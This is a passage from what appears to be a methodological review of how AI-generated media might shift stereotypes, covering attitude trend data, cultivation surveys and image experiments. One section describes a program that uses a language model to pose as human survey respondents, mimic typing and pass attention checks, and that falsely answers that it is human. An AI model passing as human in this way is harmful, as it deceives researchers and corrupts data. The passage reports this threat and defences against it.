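The mix of respondents has to stay constant too. The IAT data come from volunteers on Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take the tests. Their average age is 30, and about two thirds are women. People sent by a school or employer score higher in bias than people who heard of the site from friends. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted every month's sample to the same mix of gender, race, education, age and politics, but the volunteers are still not a representative sample of the country. They also recomputed the trends separately for people sent by a school or employer and for first-time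 test-takers, and found the same direction of change.

### How fast stereotypes moved before AI

The longest series concerns gender. In *Gender stereotypes have changed*, Eagly and colleagues combined polls that asked whether traits such as "affectionate", "ambitious" or "intelligent" were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Eagly told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that no other study had followed gender stereotypes over many decades with representative samples. In 1946, most Americans who saw a difference in intelligence thought men were more intelligent. By 2018, according to the University of Bern, 9% thought women were more intelligent and 5% thought men were. Reporting only the share who saw a difference would have hidden this reversal.

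The GSS has a question on whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after home and family. About two thirds of Americans agreed in 1977 and about a quarter in 2018. Agreement dropped quickly until the mid-1990s, hardly changed for about ten years, then started dropping again.

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes IV* covers attitudes from 2007 to 2020, using more than 7.1 million tests. Implicit bias, measured by the Implicit Association Test (IAT), fell by 65% for sexuality and by about a quarter for race and skin tone. It barely changed for age, disability and body weight. Bias in stated preferences fell on every topic, by 22% (age) to 98% (race).

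Percentage changes in bias are hard to compare because a low starting value makes even a small change look large. Charlesworth and colleagues report that stated skin-tone bias rose by 108% between 2021 and 2024, which was a rise from 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from −3 to +3. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its measure puts all the changes in the same unit. A positive result means that bias against the less favoured group increased.

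| Topic | IAT, 2007–2024 | Stated preference, 2007–2024 | IAT, 2021–2024 | Stated preference, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | −0.38 | −0.42 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Race | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Skin tone | −0.09 | −0.20 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Age | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Disability | +0.09 | −0.27 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Body weight | +0.15 | −0.29 | +0.05 | +0.07 |

The fastest entry, stated bias on sexuality, moved by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. The gender polls can be put on the same scale by assuming that people's leanings follow a bell curve and that people give the stereotyped answer when their leaning passes a threshold. The fall from almost two thirds to 14% on intelligence then implies a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations in 72 years, again about 0.02 a year. The GSS question gives about 0.026. These conversions are rough, but on three quite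 different measures, rapidly weakening stereotypes moved by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations a year. At that rate, if guesses about the share of male developers have a standard deviation of 10 points, they would shift by two or three points a decade.

If synthetic media shifted stereotypes by a few thousandths of a standard deviation a year, that would be a substantial share of the fastest change on record. The effect could be larger if other causes were pushing the other way, because trend data measure only the net change.

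The same series are much weaker as forecasts. Charlesworth, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, estimated that, at past rates, the implicit link between men and careers would take at least 134 years to disappear and the one between men and science at least 37. Extending declines of 13 to 19% in twelve years in a straight line would give roughly 50 to 80 years for both. With data up to 2024, the forecast for implicit race bias ranges from neutrality in 35 years to a doubling in 65.

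Both of the long series on gender stereotypes, Eagly's polls and the IATs in Charlesworth's account, stop in 2018, and the 2026 update does not extend them. There is therefore no baseline for the four years before the arrival of ChatGPT and commercial AI images for the beliefs most directly relevant to audits of AI-generated programmers and nurses. Project Implicit publishes its raw data, so it should be possible to fill the gap in the IAT series, but the missing polls cannot be run retroactively.

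### Generational replacement and individual change

The average belief in a population can shift even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if the 25 oldest people in a group of 100 adults guess that 90% of developers are men and the other 75 guess 80%, the average is 82.5%. Fifteen years later, the 25 oldest have died and 25 young adults who guess 70% have taken their place. The average is now 77.5%, although the other 75 still guess 80%. To detect this, researchers group respondents by year of birth. If each birth cohort's average guess stays the same over time and only the mix of cohorts changes, the cause is generational replacement.

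Now suppose the young adults grew up with synthetic images and guess 80% instead of 70%. The average will be 80%, only 2.5 points higher than it would have been. A survey that reports only the national average would show a quarter of the 10-point effect on young adults.

How plausible this is depends on whether adults change at all. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested two pictures of adult belief. In one, people update when they meet new information, and the change sticks. In the other, they settle early and then wobble around a fixed point. GSS panels from 2006 to 2014 interviewed the same people three times, two years apart, which makes it possible to tell the pictures apart:

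third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Suppose someone answers 2 on a seven-point scale and then 4. If their view has changed lastingly, the best guess for their third answer is about 4, and φ, the weight on the second answer relative to the first, is near 1. If the change was a temporary fluctuation, the two answers are equally informative, the best guess is about 3, and φ is near 0.5. Across 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour, the results were complex but somewhat closer to what we would expect if people's views are settled and their answers fluctuate around them.

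On that view, what people see while growing up matters most, so synthetic media would change a society mainly by shaping today's children. But the panels lasted only four years. A belief that shifts by 0.02 standard deviations a year would move by 0.08 in that time, far too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation in one person's answers. Slow drift among adults could therefore look like settled belief in this test. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) similarly argues that findings of stability come from short panels, while long-running ones show adults changing after major life events.

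Generational replacement alone cannot explain the recent rise in bias. Young volunteers have generally shown less bias on race and sexuality than older ones, so replacement should have kept lowering those averages, but they rose. The rise was largest among young people. Among respondents under 20, implicit bias on sexuality rose from 0.02 to 0.07 between 2021 and 2024, while among those over 40 it rose from 0.26 to 0.27. The two averages for the under-20s describe largely different people, because someone aged 18 in 2024 was 15 in 2021, and most of those who were 18 in 2021 had left the group by 2024. Only a panel could show whether the same teenagers had become more biased.

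### Why a bend after 2022 proves little

Trend researchers look for breakpoints, which are dates when the slope of a trend changes. Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit bias on five of the six older topics turned upwards between April and August 2020. Stated bias on race, skin tone, disability and body weight turned between April and December 2021. All of these turns came before ChatGPT's release, the earliest by about two and a half years.

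Trends also bend often enough for a bend to coincide with the spread of AI-generated media by chance. Since 2007 the attitude series have had two bends, a temporary reversal around 2016 on race, skin tone, disability and weight, and a lasting one after 2020. At a rate of two in 18 years, the chance that at least one falls within any given three-year window is more than one in four. The GSS plateau of the 1990s is another bend that had nothing to do with AI. With dozens of series to choose from, an analyst can nearly always find one that bent when their hypothesis predicts.

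A bend in a trend is better evidence for a suspected cause when it has the shape that cause would produce. If AI images were responsible, beliefs about occupations that generators skew should change, while beliefs the images don't touch should continue on their earlier trend. In the 2021–2024 data, all the biases moved together, including those about age and disability, which suggests a broader cause. Change should also be largest where exposure to AI images is highest. Charlesworth and colleagues ran a similar test on politics. States that voted more heavily for Trump in 2020 had stronger anti-gay bias, with a correlation of about 0.6, but the correlation between the vote and the *rise* in bias since 2021 was about zero. A researcher who looked only at levels would have wrongly linked the rise to state politics. Finding stronger stereotypes in regions that use more AI could mislead in the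 same way, because those regions may have held them before.

They also checked whether monthly searches for "sexual grooming", a theme of anti-gay rhetoric, increased before the rise in bias. Searches and stated bias peaked in the same months (r = 0.33), but neither reliably came first. Even with a narrowly defined possible cause and precise monthly data, the series could not show whether the rhetoric contributed to the rise. Testing the effect of AI content would be much harder because there is no comparable monthly record of exposure to it.

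### When a program fills in the survey

Since 2025, survey trends can also shift without any change in belief because AI programs can pass as human respondents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that takes online surveys on its own. One part reads each page, and a language model answers as an invented person with an age, income, state and memory of earlier answers. The program then imitates human reading times and types with typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers plant to catch careless respondents. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

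For stereotype research, how such a program answers matters more than how well it avoids detection. Westwood's AI respondent never endorsed two items on a scale measuring the wish for social chaos, probably because its developers had trained the model to avoid such statements. It would presumably also reject "women are less intelligent". Suppose that 14% of people see a difference in intelligence between the sexes and that AI respondents always answer "equal". If 5% of the sample is AI, the result drops by 0.7 points to 13.3%, as much as a whole year of the real trend since 1946. Chatbots have probably been trained on labour statistics, so their factual estimates would cluster near the correct figure, and beliefs would seem to be growing more accurate and more alike. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated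 respondents make some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. AI agents would also distort an IAT, because their sorting speed depends on their software and should tend to pull the average towards zero.

All of this depends on how many respondents are programs, and estimates vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried twelve detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Several tests were useless because real people failed them. Using the best five, 2.4% of the in-person group failed at least one test, compared with 6% of respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Corrected for real people who fail, and assuming the tests catch every agent, the estimated shares of agents are about 4% and 40%.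 The samples were small, between 76 and 205 respondents per platform, and people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail, so the figures are more useful for ranking platforms than for counting agents.

A Prolific-funded study found much less. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure, so the study's lead author suspects the flagged answers came from older scripted bots. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that Westwood withheld the program's code. They also argue that finishing a survey when handed a link does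 not show that the program can build up an account history and go unnoticed on a platform that tracks its members. That distinction is sound, though one of the letter's writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

A separate problem is that some people ask a chatbot for help with their survey answers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 surveys and tasks they had completed since December 2022. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of these submissions, and the rate did not rise over more than three years. But 55% of the assisted submissions included AI help on subjective answers such as attitudes. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The histories leave out other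 chatbots, which three quarters of these workers also used, so the true rate could be higher. A 1% rate would have little effect on a national average, but it would be harder to measure a trend accurately if the share jumped between survey rounds or the models behind the answers changed.

Defences against fake respondents are only partly effective. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several tests that catch different things, checking them on verified humans and changing them often. An expert who already knew all the tests built an agent that they never detected, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That cost protects commercial surveys from people who want the fee, but not from people who want to change the result. Sehgal and colleagues suggest vetting workers across many studies, because a small number cause most of the problems. Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents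 in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of removing fake respondents from an opt-in poll of 11,114 American adults. None solved the problem reliably, and matching people to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

Adding a filter for AI respondents changes a long-running survey's method. If the filter starts in 2027, results may jump that year only because the remaining respondents are different. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends contamination-aware sensitivity analyses, which would mean recalculating a result under several assumed shares of AI answers. Analysts could also publish each round with and without the filter. The safest basis for a trend is a sample that the survey organisation draws itself, for example from home addresses, with some interviews in person. It costs far more than an opt-in panel,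 but it is the only source in which interviewers meet any of the respondents.

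## Cultivation surveys: comparing heavy and light media users

Trend surveys track a population's beliefs but not what each respondent watches or reads. Cultivation surveys record both for the same people. Cultivation is the theory that long, heavy media use moves people's picture of the world towards the one the media show. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it at the University of Pennsylvania from the late 1960s, when three networks dominated American television. If the theory is right, people who watch a lot of television should describe the world more as television shows it than otherwise similar people who watch little. Almost all the disagreement since then has been about whether the heavy and light viewers being compared are otherwise similar.

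### Gerbner's method

Gerbner's research programme starts with the companies, advertisers and regulators that decide which shows get made. In *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) describe television drama as an assembly-line product made to a few formulas, so they expected viewers to see much the same patterns on any channel.

The next step is to code what the programmes contain. The team taped about a week of network drama a year, 1,674 programmes between 1967 and 1979, and trained coders for several weeks to record physical violence, including slapstick and accidents. Two pairs of coders worked through each programme separately. The team then scored their agreement as

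agreement = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If the pairs disagree on 10% of characters and would disagree on 40% by chance alone, the score is 0.75. Scores for the items in the team's violence index ranged from 0.65 to 0.86.

The researchers then compare the coded television content with official statistics and write a survey question with a "television answer", the one closer to what the screen shows. In prime-time drama between 1969 and 1976, 64% of major characters were involved in violence, while the official figure for the US was 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. So the researchers asked people whether their chance of being involved in some kind of violence in any given week was "one in ten" or "one in a hundred", and counted "one in ten" as the television answer.

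Finally, the researchers subtract the share of light viewers who choose that answer from the share of heavy viewers who do. In this report, light viewers usually watched under two hours a day and heavy viewers more than four. Suppose 39% of light viewers and 52% of heavy viewers say "one in ten". The difference, which Gerbner's team call the cultivation differential, is 13 points. The researchers then repeat the subtraction within groups, for example among people who went to college, to see whether the difference remains.

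In *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994), the media scholar W. James Potter objects that neither answer offered in the violence question matches the television figure or the real one. The official rate covers a year, so the weekly chance was about one in 16,000. Even the highest crime estimate that Gerbner's team mention, 3.3 victims per 100 people, works out at about one in 1,600 a week. People who chose the "realistic" answer were therefore also far too pessimistic, unless they were counting scuffles that crime surveys miss. Potter recommends asking for a percentage instead, which would also suit questions about the share of developers who are men.

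Researchers now distinguish first-order beliefs, which are estimates of facts (such as how many developers are men), from second-order beliefs, which are attitudes, feelings and values (such as the view that women are unsuited to the work). A content audit can supply the television answer to a first-order question, because an auditor can count the men. For second-order beliefs, researchers have to guess what viewers infer. Gerbner's team assumed that a high count of violent acts would lead viewers to see the world as dangerous. Potter points out that a viewer who sees the criminal caught every week might conclude that the world is safe. AI images raise the same problem, since it isn't obvious what, if anything, viewers infer from the many smiling women in Ideogram's pictures.

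The two kinds of belief can also differ when the questions sound alike. Potter describes a study in which people rated how afraid they were of becoming a victim of each of 16 crimes, and then how likely they thought that was. Almost 80% of the variation in fear was unrelated to perceived likelihood, and the fear ratings gave stronger evidence of cultivation.

### What the surveys found

Three large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the average correlation at around 0.1. The first, from the 1990s, found an r of 0.091, and nearly all its underlying studies had questioned people only once, according to *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014). The largest, published in 2021, covers research since the 1970s and found an r of 0.107 from 3,842 results in 406 samples. Each sample supplied nine or ten results on average, so its model treats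 results from the same people as related. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an r of 0.123 for social media, based on 460 results from 66 samples.

If a population is split evenly between heavy and light viewers, and half of all respondents give the television answer, an r of 0.107 means that about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers give it. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on how it compares with other influences and whether it accumulates.

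A meta-analysis of television and gender-role attitudes found almost the same correlation, r = 0.102, across 57,542 people in 69 samples, with no sign of a decline over nearly fifty years. The link was weaker for attitudes to women's place in public life and at work than for attitudes to home and family. Beliefs about who writes software concern work, so 0.1 may be too high a starting guess for them.

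Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, both leading proponents of the theory, worked on all three of the large meta-analyses. Morgan co-wrote the 1980 report with Gerbner, and he and Shanahan are two of the four writers of *Cultivation at 50* (Morgan, Perloff and colleagues, 2026), a history of the theory's first 50 years. Their involvement is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but anyone doing a meta-analysis has to decide which studies qualify and which of a study's many coefficients to use. An estimate of similar scale from researchers with no stake in the theory would be reassuring.

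The 2021 analysis also found larger effects in smaller samples, a common sign of publication bias. A correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant in a sample of 100 people, but only about 0.06 in a sample of 1,000. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published will mostly be those that overestimated the effect by chance. The pattern could have other causes, such as small studies measuring viewing more carefully, but the true average is probably somewhat below 0.107.

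Supporters and critics can both use the fact that the average stayed within a fairly narrow range across decades and many features of the studies. Supporters take this as evidence of a general and durable influence. But if television were changing beliefs through what it shows, the link should be stronger for people who watch the programmes that show it. Bilandzic and Rössler (2004), in *Life according to television*, reviewed nine studies that measured both total viewing and viewing of crime programmes. In seven of them, people who watched more crime drama did not hold more crime-related beliefs, and in six, watching some other genre was more closely associated with those beliefs. The 2021 analysis likewise found a stronger link for total viewing than for particular genres, although the gap narrowed over time. Gerbner's original theory predicts a stronger link for total viewing because it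 treats all of television as one system, but so does the hypothesis that heavy viewers differ from light viewers in some way unrelated to programmes.

### One confounder can remove the effect

In 1980, the sociologists Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch separately reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. People with less education and lower incomes tend to watch more television and to be more fearful and mistrustful. Gerbner's team had mostly controlled for such differences one at a time. When Hughes and Hirsch controlled for several at once, the cultivation effects disappeared, according to Jamieson and Romer.

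A partial correlation shows how that can happen. It estimates how closely viewing (v) and a belief (b) go together among people with the same education (e):

partial r = (r_vb − r_ve × r_be) / √[(1 − r_ve²)(1 − r_be²)]

Suppose that viewing has a correlation of 0.11 with a feeling of alienation and −0.33 with education. In Gerbner's data, education and alienation had a correlation of −0.31, so more educated people tended to feel less alienated. Multiplying −0.33 by −0.31 gives 0.102, the correlation that education alone would produce between viewing and alienation. Subtracting this from 0.11 leaves 0.008, and dividing by the formula's denominator, 0.90, gives a partial correlation of about 0.01. Controlling for education therefore removes almost all of the correlation between viewing and alienation, even though neither one's correlation with education is especially strong.

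The result depends heavily on the correlation between education and viewing, which is a made-up value here. If it were −0.20, the partial correlation would be about 0.05, half the original correlation. If the survey measured education with a reliability of only 0.5, both of education's correlations would shrink by about 30%, and the partial correlation in the first example would be 0.06. Analysts would then wrongly conclude that viewing had a small effect of its own, because they had not fully controlled for education.

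Controls can also remove part of a real effect. Gerbner and colleagues report that schoolchildren who watch more television do worse at school. If viewing causes some of that, and doing badly at school makes people more mistrustful, then controlling for education would hide some of television's effect on mistrust. Researchers can't determine from a single survey whether education is a confounder or a route by which television affects mistrust.

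In Gerbner's own data, the controls weakened most correlations but did not remove them all. In a national survey in the 1980 report, an index of beliefs about crime and danger had a correlation of 0.16 with viewing. Controlling for income alone or education alone reduced it to 0.13, and controlling for seven characteristics at once reduced it to 0.10. Gerbner and colleagues accept that the overall link between alienation and viewing seems to disappear under simultaneous controls, as Hughes had found. That correlation remained at 0.14 among people who had been to college but fell to 0.01 among those who had stopped at high school.

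### Non-viewers and the choice of cut-off points

Hirsch also found that people who never watched television were the most fearful and alienated group, although the theory predicts that they should be the least affected by it. The most extreme viewers were also less fearful than heavy viewers. Controls could not explain this pattern. Non-viewers were a small and unusual group in the 1970s, so something else about their lives may explain their answers, and the same could be true of any other group in the comparison.

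When answers don't rise or fall steadily with viewing time, the result depends on where researchers draw the line between light and heavy viewers. Suppose there are four equal groups, and the share who say they are afraid is 60% among people who never watch, 45% among those who watch one or two hours a day, 55% at three to five hours, and 50% at six or more. Comparing one or two hours with three to five gives a cultivation differential of +10. Comparing everyone under three hours with everyone at six or more gives −2.5. Potter found that published studies drew the line in very different places, with one defining heavy viewing as three hours or more, another as over four, and a third as six or more.

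Gerbner's team replied that "light" and "heavy" were always relative terms that depended on how much the people in each sample watched. Potter thinks this misses the problem, which is that moving the line between the groups can change the finding. He divided one set of data in four ways and never found a straight-line relationship between viewing and belief, although the ordinary correlations were weakly positive, as usual. He recommends that researchers plot belief against hours of viewing so that readers can see the shape of the relationship.

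Those hours are also self-reported. Potter found that no cultivation study up to 1994 had observed viewing directly. One team compared a diary with a rating scale from "never" to "often" and found low, inconsistent agreement except for cartoons. The diary was more closely related to beliefs. By the reliability formula in the section on belief surveys, such error can halve a correlation, so the true r behind an observed 0.107 could be about 0.21. Measurement error therefore lowers the published figure while confounding and publication bias raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

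Reverse causation adds to the uncertainty, because frightened people may stay at home and watch television. Gerbner and colleagues followed New Jersey schoolchildren from one year to the next and found that viewing predicted later fear and mistrust, but also that fear and mistrust seemed to predict later viewing. As they note, the two findings are compatible, but this means that a one-off survey measures the sum of both effects.

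### The replies: mainstreaming, resonance and shared exposure

Gerbner's team responded to the reanalyses by examining where the effect appeared. They named one pattern mainstreaming, in which heavy viewing draws groups that would otherwise disagree towards a common view. Among people on low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers gave the television answer to the question about violence. Among people with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers gave that answer, while heavy viewers gave it almost as often as people on low incomes.

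Mainstreaming can also reverse the sign of the correlation. Heavy viewing was associated with more sexist answers in most groups, but with less sexist answers among non-white respondents (r = −0.09 after controls). Gerbner and colleagues argue that these groups started on opposite sides of the view presented on television and moved towards it. The two movements would partly cancel in a single average, so beliefs can become more alike while the mean barely changes.

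Gerbner's team used the term "resonance" for a stronger effect when what is on screen matches the viewer's own life. Doob and Macdonald found in 1979 that the link between viewing and fear in Toronto disappeared once they accounted for neighbourhood crime. Gerbner's team noticed that the link was strongest in high-crime areas and suggested that people there got a "double dose". In their own survey, they had not measured local crime, so they used income as a proxy. After controls, the correlation between viewing and beliefs about danger was 0.13 among low-income city dwellers and zero among high-income ones.

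These ideas are plausible, but together they can explain almost any result. If the link is strongest among people who already have reason to hold the belief, that counts as resonance, and if it is strongest among people who don't, that counts as mainstreaming. The ideas can be tested only if researchers say in advance which groups will show which pattern. The income result also has more ordinary explanations. Gerbner's team mention that a group already at 84% has little room to rise. Another possibility is that people with good incomes who watch television for more than four hours a day may be retired or ill, and might therefore resemble poorer viewers. Interest in mainstreaming has lasted nonetheless. Commenting on the fiftieth-anniversary essay, Daniel Romer says that mainstreaming "remains to be fully appreciated" by cultivation researchers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's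 *Cumulative Exposure*.

The reply most relevant to synthetic media is that comparing heavy and light viewers misses any effect they share, such as any effect of AI images that nearly everyone sees. This is correct, but a survey cannot measure the shared effect, which could be large or zero. An r of 0.1 is therefore not evidence of a larger effect.

One way to look for a shared effect is to compare years instead of people. Jamieson and Romer coded violence in 475 hours of popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010 and matched it with Gallup polls in 25 of those years. Education and income hardly change from one year to the next, so they cannot easily confound the comparison. After removing long-term trends and allowing for the crime rate, they found that more people were afraid to walk alone at night in years with more violent drama. People were no more likely in those years to say that crime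 in their area had risen. Jamieson and Romer think that violent drama makes people more afraid without changing their factual beliefs. The finding is fragile because it rests on only 25 data points, but it suggests that researchers studying synthetic media should measure feelings as well as beliefs. If they asked only what share of developers are men, they could miss a change in how people feel about women in the job.

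### A survey about a stereotype

Most of this research concerns crime and mistrust. Davis-Delano, Galliher and Gone (2023), in *The Same Old Story*, applied the method to stereotypes of American Indians, whom most Americans rarely meet and the media seldom show except as warriors or sages from the past. They surveyed 903 White Americans who had always lived in the US, more than half of whom had never had a close relationship with an American Indian. Respondents estimated how many hours they spent on television, books, news, sports and social media on an average day, and how many films they watched each month. They also rated how much they agreed that "Native Americans are" brave, violent, poor and so on.

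The table gives the correlations between media use and each group of beliefs, controlling for age, gender, education, politics and close relationships with American Indians. With 903 people, any figure between −0.065 and 0.065 could easily be due to chance.

| Belief | Examples of traits | Television | Social media | All six media combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrior | fighter, brave, tough | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
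| Noble | wise, spiritual, in touch with nature | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Violent | brutal, aggressive | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Casino | greedy, manipulative | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Degraded | poor, school dropout, addicted | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

Davis-Delano and colleagues predicted positive correlations for the first three rows because earlier content studies had found those portrayals to be common. The results support this prediction for the warrior belief, but for the noble belief they clearly support it only for social media use. They do not support it for the violent belief, even though all twelve of the films people recalled most often included violence by an American Indian character. The negative correlations for the degraded stereotype surprised the researchers, who suggest that people who post on social media may avoid openly negative portrayals because these attract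 criticism.

A simpler explanation is that people who report more media use describe American Indians more favourably in general. That would produce the whole table, because the two positive rows consist mostly of compliments and the three negative rows mostly of insults. The favourable answers could come from a wish to seem unprejudiced or from some trait that the survey did not measure. Davis-Delano and colleagues argue convincingly that the warrior belief is unlikely to make people use more media in general, but they acknowledge that an unidentified third factor could explain both the belief and the media use.

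The same survey illustrates the effect of controls. Heavy users of social media averaged 3.83 out of 5 on the warrior belief and light users 3.21, a standardised difference of 0.96, which most researchers would call large. These averages, which appear to be unadjusted, imply that level of social media use accounts for about 8% of the variation in the belief. After the controls, it accounts for 1.5%. Reporting only the first comparison would be misleading, because most of the gap is due to other differences between the two groups, probably including age.

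### What carries over to synthetic media

Bilandzic and Rössler identify two assumptions behind Gerbner's use of total viewing. One is that content is much the same everywhere, because producers aim at the widest possible audience. The other is that people watch at certain times of day and take whatever is on. Both were already doubtful for television, where viewers have favourite genres, and they are much harder to defend for synthetic media. In *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026) write that filter bubbles and AI-generated content have undermined the notion of a large, uniform audience.

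AI therefore has no single equivalent of the television answer. The programmers in Stable Diffusion's images were nearly all men, whereas most of the developers in Gemini 2.5's written profiles were women. Suppose that light users of AI guess that 80% of developers are men. Half of the heavy users see mostly generated images and guess 84%, while the other half read mostly Gemini's text and guess 76%. The heavy users' average guess is also 80%, so Gerbner's comparison would find no effect, even though AI had moved every heavy user's guess by four points.

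Content can still be uniform within a single AI model, even though it varies across the medium. Some of the models that van der Linden and colleagues tested hardly varied the workers they described. Gerbner's assumption of consistent content might therefore hold fairly well among people who all rely on one model. Mainstreaming might happen within each of these groups while the groups' beliefs grow further apart.

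A cultivation survey for synthetic media would need a separate "AI answer" for each respondent, taken from logs of what that person saw. Researchers would then test whether people's guesses lean towards their own AI answers. This would be a stricter test than Gerbner's, because low education or a habit of agreeing with survey questions would tend to push all heavy users the same way, whereas an effect of content should push users of different models in different directions. Such detailed logs are probably worth collecting, since Hermann and colleagues found that, for social media, exposure to specific kinds of content had stronger links than general use.

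Personal logs would make reverse causation harder to rule out, because users can request content that fits their existing stereotypes, and recommendation systems then offer them more of it. So if a survey found that frequent users of image generators gave more sexist answers, it would not show whether the use or the sexist beliefs came first. Hermann and colleagues found weaker links in studies that measured active use, such as posting. If that holds for AI, surveys should record the content people request separately from the content they see without asking, because only their requests directly express what they already believed.

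## Controlled experiments: what short exposure does

Experimenters randomly assign people to see different content and then compare the groups' answers. This rules out reverse causation, because participants don't choose what they see. With enough people, the groups start out alike in education, politics and earlier beliefs, so a later difference must come from the content or from chance. The comparison group also gives a direct estimate of what the others would have believed without the content. However, most of these experiments last less than an hour, and their results conflict on whether stereotyped AI images strengthen stereotypes.

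### A test with a fixed number of women and men

The most direct test comes from Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. They ran three online experiments with 1,881 American adults, using Stable Diffusion XL pictures of people in six stereotypically male occupations, such as engineer, physicist and software developer, and six stereotypically female ones, such as nurse and librarian. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts one at a time from a list, saw four pictures for each, and said how many looked like real photographs. They did not know that the researchers had fixed how many of the four showed a woman.

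Participants then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT), the timed sorting task, which here measured how much more strongly they linked brilliance with men than with women. The first experiment had five groups of about 165 people. The comparison group saw only objects, such as books and a DVD. In the table, a positive d means less bias than in the comparison group.

| Pictures per occupation that fitted the stereotype | Average IAT score | Reduction in bias (d) | 95% interval |
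|---|---|---|---|
| None shown (objects only) | 0.20 | – | – |
| 4 of 4 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.27 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.09 to 0.34 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.14 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.50 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise bias. People who saw only male engineers and female nurses scored slightly lower than those who saw books and DVDs, a difference easily explained by chance. Only the counter-stereotypic pictures, which showed only female engineers and male nurses, had a statistically significant effect, and they lowered bias. The scores also don't follow the gender ratio. If they did, they would fall steadily down the table, but the balanced group scored highest.

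The effect of counter-stereotypic pictures was smaller in each later experiment. In the second, the reduction was d = 0.13 compared with the objects-only group (not significant) and d = 0.21 compared with people who took the IAT without seeing any pictures (barely significant). In the third, the group that saw counter-stereotypic pictures scored slightly higher than the objects-only group (d = −0.08). Sim and colleagues note that they ran the third experiment in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, when people may have been tired of news about diversity programmes. That could explain the result, but a simpler explanation is that the true effect is small and the first experiment overestimated it by chance. Averaging the three comparisons with the objects-only groups gives a d of about 0.11, with an interval from just below zero to about 0.24.

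The two experiments also gave inconsistent results about which groups responded more strongly. In the first, the effect of the pictures depended on how often people used image generators but not on their age, and in the second the reverse was true. Because the experiments were nearly identical, this difference is probably due to chance.

### Why the result leaves small effects open

Sim and colleagues chose their group sizes to detect a d of 0.30. Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. For the usual target of 80%, with two groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a good approximation is

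people needed per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a d of 0.30 takes about 175 people per group, close to the 176 that Sim and colleagues calculated. Detecting a d of 0.05 takes about 6,300 per group, because an effect six times smaller needs 36 times as many people. Comparing two groups would then take more than 12,000 participants, over six times the total in all three experiments.

With 165 people per group, a true effect of 0.05 would produce a significant result only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect. The difference between two groups of this size has to reach about 0.22 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the size of the true effect at least fourfold, and roughly one in ten would point in the wrong direction.

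An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would matter if it lasted, because the fastest-changing stereotypes in the trend data took about two years to move that far, at 0.02 to 0.03 a year. With reasonable confidence, the first experiment rules out only increases of more than about 0.16 in this kind of bias after a few minutes of wholly stereotyped pictures.

The choice of test may also have hidden an effect. The pictures showed who works as an engineer or a nurse, while the IAT measured whether people link men with brilliance. Participants could come to believe that a larger share of engineers are men without linking men more strongly with brilliance. Sim and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate that share, which is the belief the pictures were most likely to change.

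### Strong beliefs leave little room to move

Sim and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped pictures had little effect because participants already held the stereotype, and a brief reminder does little to strengthen an existing belief. The objects-only group had also seen male engineers in films, advertisements and offices all their lives, so the experiment measured only the effect of a few more pictures.

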